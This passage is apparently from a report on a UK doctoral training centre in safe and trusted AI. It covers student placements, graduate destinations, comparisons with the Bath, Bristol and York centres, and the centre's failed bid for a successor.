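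A year later, Bezou-Vrakatseli joined the institute's ethics team and organised a session at a techUK conference. Andrei-Bogdan Balcau mainly attended training and workshops on digital twins, computer models of particular real things, such as a patient's heart. Both say in STAI CDT's *Insights from the Turing Enrichment Scheme* (2025) that the placement broadened their research and contacts.

Jorgensen's account shows the clearest link between a placement and a thesis. She spent six months at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. There she helped to review ways of collecting demographic data to detect bias in algorithms, and investigated which methods of reducing bias are legal under UK and EU law. In STAI CDT's *Mackenzie Jorgensen on her internship* (2023), she said she planned to bring the legal work into her thesis. After her final examination, she told STAI CDT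 (2025) that the thesis includes a classification of these methods that is relevant to UK discrimination law.

Jorgensen advised other students to do an internship in their second year. By then a student should know the thesis well enough to see what would be useful to it, and still has time to use what they learn. She also called PhDs "extremely individual" and found it invigorating to work in a team again, even though she was in a cohort programme and had helped to run its ethics reading group and lunchtime discussions. Training with other people evidently did not feel to her like working with them on a shared task.

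Shorter fellowships can avoid a long absence. Israel Mason-Williams, an aligned student, spent three months in early 2025 on the Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy, while continuing the PhD. *My Experience as a Talos Fellow* (Mason-Williams, 2025) recounts that the 20 fellows had weekly readings and debates and attended a policy summit in Brussels. The fellowship prompted a paper arguing that AI research needs stronger reproducibility standards if governments are to base rules on it. The paper recommended registering experiments in advance, using proper statistical tests and publishing negative results.

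In 2026 Mason-Williams joined a five-month programme on evaluating AI systems, as one of 40 fellows chosen from more than 600 applicants. The programme ended with a week in Valencia, where the fellows presented their research. In *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*, Mason-Williams (2026) concluded that an evaluation makes sense only in relation to the question someone wants to answer, and that the training had made it easier to judge whether a test measures what it should.

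A six-month placement takes a full-time student about 110 working days, about twelve times as many as the year's four main events combined. Few of the students who wrote about their placements discuss what they gave up to spend that time away. They wrote for the centre's news pages, and the centre has published no comparable account by someone who turned down a placement or regretted one.

### Where graduates have gone

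In July 2021, two years after the first students arrived, the centre could not yet say what its graduates did next. By 2026 it had published the destinations of several. Sophia Kalanovska, of the first cohort, started a company called Tromero. Six more graduates spoke at the July 2026 retreat. Brückner had worked at a start-up, where clients' needs shaped the research, and Alex Jackson had won funding for a project from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder of ambitious research. The other four had taken postdoctoral research posts:

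- Bezou-Vrakatseli went abroad.
- Jorgensen joined the Turing Institute to study human oversight and governance of AI.
- Waller saw postdoctoral research as a way to explore different fields.
- Richard Willis joined a project on cooperation between AI systems, funded by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

Five of these seven graduates continued in research and two joined start-ups. None went to a large company or a government department, even though the centre designed its training with industrial partners. These seven may not be typical, because the centre chose whom to invite and whose news to publish, and they are only a small part of a programme that planned for 65. Graduates who joined a bank or left AI would be less likely to appear on a panel about research careers.

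## How the design compares with other UKRI AI centres

UKRI has funded 28 AI centres in two rounds, with 16 in the first, including STAI, and 12 in 2023. Of the other first-round centres, the University of Bath's centre for accountable, responsible and transparent AI (ART-AI) has the theme closest to STAI's, and the University of Bristol's centre for interactive AI organises its first year very differently from STAI. Of the 2023 centres, the University of York's Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS) is the closest to STAI in subject.

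| | STAI | ART-AI (Bath) | Interactive AI (Bristol) | SAINTS (York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First students | 2019 | 2019 | 2019 | 2024 |
| Theme | safety and trust, mainly through symbolic AI | accountability, responsibility and transparency | AI systems that work with people in the loop | safety of AI systems throughout their lives |
| Disciplines admitted | computer science and related subjects | computing, engineering, humanities and social sciences | computer science, mathematics and related subjects | computing, engineering, mathematics, economics, health sciences, law, philosophy, sociology |
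| First year | research, with training beside it | taught master's-level year | taught year ending in a summer project | many taught courses for six months, then more research |
| Assessment of training | not published | coursework and exams, 60% needed to continue | projects, reports and presentations; pass mark not stated | group and individual assessments; pass mark not stated |
| Placements | offered, no stated requirement | optional, up to six months | optional, one to three months | "research exchanges", length not stated |
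| Cohort size | 11 to 20 | at least 10 funded places | 11 in 2023 | about 12 |
| Universities | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cohort sizes are not quite comparable. STAI's figures are for students who started in the three years for which it published numbers. Bath's figure comes from an advertisement, *PhD positions in Bath (UK)* (2019), Bristol's is a count of the names on the University of Bristol's *2023 Cohort* page, and York's is a target. The four centres' cohorts are still roughly the same size, so the centres differ mainly in whom they admit and how they use the first year.

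### A taught year or training beside research

Bath and Bristol follow the 1+3 model. At Bath the first year is a Master of Research course. Students take specialist units in their home discipline, introductory units in the other two groups of disciplines, and four compulsory units, which include a report setting out the thesis. According to ART-AI, they must score 60% overall to start the research phase, which is higher than the usual 50% pass mark for a British master's degree. The University of Bath's *Department of Computer Science Programme Catalogue 2023/4* (2023) lists 60 taught credits and 30 project credits. At the usual British rate of ten hours' study per credit, the taught part takes about 600 hours.

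The University of Bristol's *Foundation Year* page lists machine learning, computational logic, dialogue, data science, reasoning under uncertainty and responsible AI as first-year subjects. The logic unit and the argumentation theory in the dialogue unit overlap with STAI's specialisms. Students work in teams of three to five on a real problem. In the research methods unit, they present topics from the literature and plan their next project. A mid-year winter school introduces them to older students, industry partners and possible supervisors.

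The summer project leads into the thesis. Students who already know what they want to research write a literature review, check that the idea is feasible and build a small working version. Others can try two smaller projects, with up to two supervisory teams, and develop one into a thesis. Bristol's partners strongly recommended this flexibility. It addresses the main drawback of STAI's arrangement, which is that students choose their topic early.

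However, centres with a taught year do not always let students choose their project late. In 2022 ART-AI asked applicants for a research proposal, preferably on the advertised project they were applying for, though they could change direction later. Manchester, which runs a newer centre with Cambridge, also teaches students for a year, but they identify a project when they apply, according to the University of Manchester's *Programme* page. York has less than a full taught year but lets students choose later. Its applicants need neither a proposal nor a supervisor. They attend a selection day with an interview and team activities, and settle on a project only after York has offered them a place, according to the University of York's *SAINTS CDT* page. STAI could also have let students choose later without adding any teaching, but its supervisors would have lost the chance to pick a student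 for a project they had designed.

At the July 2022 meeting, representatives of the centres told UKRI that some students on the 1+3 model stayed in the mindset of a master's degree and saw the taught first year as a top-up to their education rather than the start of a PhD. They said that going to lectures reinforced this impression. Some centres had responded by cutting taught modules and assessing research-group activities, such as journal clubs, instead.

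The representatives also said that students who focused on publications lost enthusiasm for training, particularly in soft skills. UKRI's notes don't link this problem to either model, but it is probably worse where training runs alongside research. A STAI student may have a conference deadline in the same week as an ethics class, whereas a Bath student finishes most of the compulsory teaching before having much to publish. The notes record staff impressions and include no figures on how many students finished or how well they did under each model.

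The best argument for a taught year is a mixed intake. The University of Bath's *Bath trains new generation of leaders in accountable, responsible and transparent AI* (2019) describes a plan to recruit at least 60 students, including AI specialists, engineers, social scientists and policy experts. A sociologist who plans to study hiring algorithms needs to know how machine learning works, and a computer scientist in the same cohort needs to know what an interview can establish. They are unlikely to learn this from an occasional seminar, and a supervisor in one field may not be able to teach the other. Compulsory teaching is also one way to protect core AI skills, which the representatives at the 2022 meeting feared students would lose in a push towards multidisciplinary research "for the sake of it".

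STAI had less need of a taught year because its intake was narrower. But the University of Bristol's intake was similar to STAI's. Its *About the Centre* page describes students from computer science, mathematics and "cognate disciplines", so a mixed intake can't be the only reason for a taught year. Even two computer scientists may have studied quite different parts of AI.

Placements reduce the time available for research. A Bath student who takes a six-month placement has about two and a half years left for research after the taught year. A STAI student who does the same has three and a half years, less the time spent on training. Bristol's placements are shorter, so they take less time from research. The university arranged them with companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Thales, and with other universities. York says that its partners will provide research exchanges "as part of your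 PhD", which sounds firmer than STAI's offer of opportunities, but it doesn't say whether every student must take one.

UKRI's rules for the 2023 round required every centre to have "a formal, assessable programme of taught coursework" but left open when students should take it. The 1+3 model continues at Manchester and at Bristol's successor centre, which focuses on practice-oriented AI. The University of Bristol's *Practice-Oriented Artificial Intelligence* describes a first year of seminars, workshops, projects and "flipped classroom" sessions, in which students study the material beforehand and use class time to work on it. Students also join group projects with other cohorts, on problems supplied by partners, according to the university's *Foundation Year information* page. Bristol seems to be trying to keep the taught year while making it feel less like another master's degree.

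STAI's arrangement makes sense for computer scientists who arrive with a good project, but would be much harder to defend for a cohort that included lawyers and sociologists. York's six months of concentrated teaching may be a good compromise for such a group, but its first students are only in their third year.

### Proving a system safe and keeping it safe

York built its centre around the problem that AI systems, and the settings where people use them, keep changing. The example in the published summary of York's bid (UKRI, 2023) is a cancer-screening service that has to adapt to regional differences in care and to new medical knowledge without endangering patients or building in racial or social inequalities. People may also use AI differently over time, with doctors relying on it more or a car company moving from supervised to fully autonomous driving. After such changes, evidence that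 a system was safe at launch may no longer apply.

STAI's founding approach is strongest on planning and proof. York's research themes focus more on detecting when conditions have changed and deciding how to respond, as when a newly waxed floor invalidates a delivery robot's guarantee. The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* page lists monitoring, safe retraining, the transfer of control between people and AI, and "dynamic safety cases" among the themes. A dynamic safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it changes as new evidence comes in.

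Much of this work falls outside computing. An engineer can design the monitoring, but a lawyer may have to work out who is liable when a warning is ignored, and a health researcher may know why staff ignore warnings. York therefore admits students from all these fields and puts those who can't program through a boot camp before the course begins.

STAI's narrower focus means its students have more technical methods in common than York's, which helps when they need someone to check their work. A proof that a controller stays within its limits is among the strongest kinds of evidence for a safety case. Producing such a proof for a neural network takes years of specialised training, and a student attempting it benefits from having people nearby who can find mistakes. Someone who wants to develop new verification methods would probably find more suitable colleagues at STAI, but York would probably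 be better for someone who wants to work for a safety regulator.

The University of York's page *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* also describes SAINTS as "the UK's first multidisciplinary PhD programme focused solely on the safety" of AI. The university's earlier announcement, *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023), used the words "first and only". By then, STAI had been training students in safe and trusted AI for four years.

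The claim is defensible because of the word "multidisciplinary". STAI taught its students ethics and responsible research, but it recruited mainly from computing and related subjects. Bath mixed disciplines from the start, but its subject was wider than safety. The University of York's *UKRI AI SAINTS CDT* page also describes the programme as "the UK's first PhD programme wholly dedicated to the safety of AI", a claim that depends on the word "wholly". STAI works on trust as well as safety, but York's own research themes include explainability, human autonomy and whether society finds a system acceptable, and STAI would count at least the first of these as trust. If such topics are part of safety, STAI also fits the description and began five years before York's first students arrived, and if they aren't, SAINTS doesn't fit it either.

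### Three centres in Bath

STAI's students have had some contact with the more mixed centres. On 28 and 29 October 2025, STAI, ART-AI and the University of Exeter's centre for environmental intelligence held a joint conference in Bath. More than 120 students, academics and industry representatives attended, and students from the three centres submitted over 40 posters, according to ART-AI's *The 2025 UKRI Inter AI CDT Conference*. Each centre awarded a poster prize, and Ouyang, who had built the data-science benchmark, won STAI's.

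Students ran several of the sessions. Matt Barker of STAI chaired one on influencing policy, with speakers from Parliament and the UK AI Security Institute. STAI CDT reported that the speakers explained how researchers can give evidence to parliamentary committees and how to start a career in AI safety. Two Bath students put participants into interdisciplinary teams to invent an AI product and make a poster about it. Exeter students presented work on forecasting the impact of tropical cyclones in the Philippines and on balancing supply and demand in the electricity grid.

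Caitlin Bentley, a co-director of STAI, led a workshop on why it is difficult to collaborate across disciplines. Technical researchers may value a new method that has no current application, while social scientists may care more about how AI affects society. Participants discussed how to reconcile these ideas of good research. Students in a cohort of mostly computer scientists have fewer chances to meet this problem in person, and two days in Bath can only introduce them to it.

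In 2022, centre representatives had suggested sharing some training across all 16 centres, so that each would have less to organise. The conference was a smaller version of this idea, with three centres sharing the speakers and the work.

### The bid that failed and the programme that followed

By the time of the conference, STAI had lost its bid for a successor centre. UKRI had offered up to £117 million for 10 to 15 centres and said it would judge new and existing centres by the same criteria. It would not give reviewers information about the existing ones. Formally, reviewers could therefore consider STAI's record only as far as the applicants described it in their proposal.

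After panel meetings in April 2023, UKRI invited 32 teams to submit full proposals, including Elizabeth Black's team, which was bidding for a centre in Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI (STaR-AI). UKRI named the 12 centres it would fund on the eve of that November's AI Safety Summit. The list includes York's centre and Bristol's successor centre, but not STaR-AI or any centre led by Bath. Bath's existing centre, ART-AI, was still holding workshops and seminars in late 2026, according to its home page, *UKRI CDT in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI*.

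UKRI's announcement gives no reasons for rejecting particular bids. Overall, UKRI funded fewer centres more generously, with an average grant of £9.75 million, compared with £6.25 million in the first round. STaR-AI's subject was probably not the problem. Six of the 32 titles included safety, trust, responsibility or dependability, and UKRI funded three of the six: York's, one at Edinburgh on language technology, and one on robotics that Heriot-Watt runs with Edinburgh. But STaR-AI therefore had strong competitors in its own field.

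The bid would have changed both what the centre taught and whom it admitted. Students would have learned data-driven as well as symbolic AI, and how to combine them in hybrid systems that make up for the weaknesses of each. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield, which combined a symbolic requirement with a learned model, was already such a hybrid, and Belardinelli was on the bid team. The applicants kept the original argument for the programme, that symbolic AI was particularly well suited to safety and trust.

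Students would also have studied social science, law and philosophy, and seen applications in finance, health, logistics and security. Supervisors from different disciplines would have worked together. The applicants proposed personalised training plans for people without a computing background, whereas Bath has a common first year. With a personalised plan, a lawyer can skip a course in advanced mathematics that is irrelevant to their thesis. But these plans take more staff time to arrange, and students who follow different plans have fewer classes together, which weakens one of the main reasons for having a cohort.

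King's has reused the name in its newer programme, the King's Prize Doctoral Programme in Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI. King's says the students have supervisors from several disciplines and work on subjects ranging from verification techniques for certifying AI systems to the effects of AI on work. The programme has kept much of the breadth of the failed bid, along with regular training and cohort activities. However, its supporting departments are all at King's, whereas three of the nine academics on the bid team were from Imperial. King's has not published the programme's length, start date or number of students, so applicants can't yet tell whether their cohort would be similar in size to STAI's.

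Full-time students in STAI's fifth cohort started in October 2023 with four years of funding and should finish in autumn 2027. Part-time students and those who take a break will finish later. STAI has not published an end date. Bristol expects its last cohort, which also started in 2023, to graduate in July 2027.

Since then, STAI's calls have been for aligned students. Its 2025 call offered just one four-year studentship, due to start in June 2025, for a project on participatory auditing of AI assistants that generate articles. If someone took it up full-time, STAI will have at least one student until mid-2029, well over a year after most of the last UKRI-funded cohort should have left.
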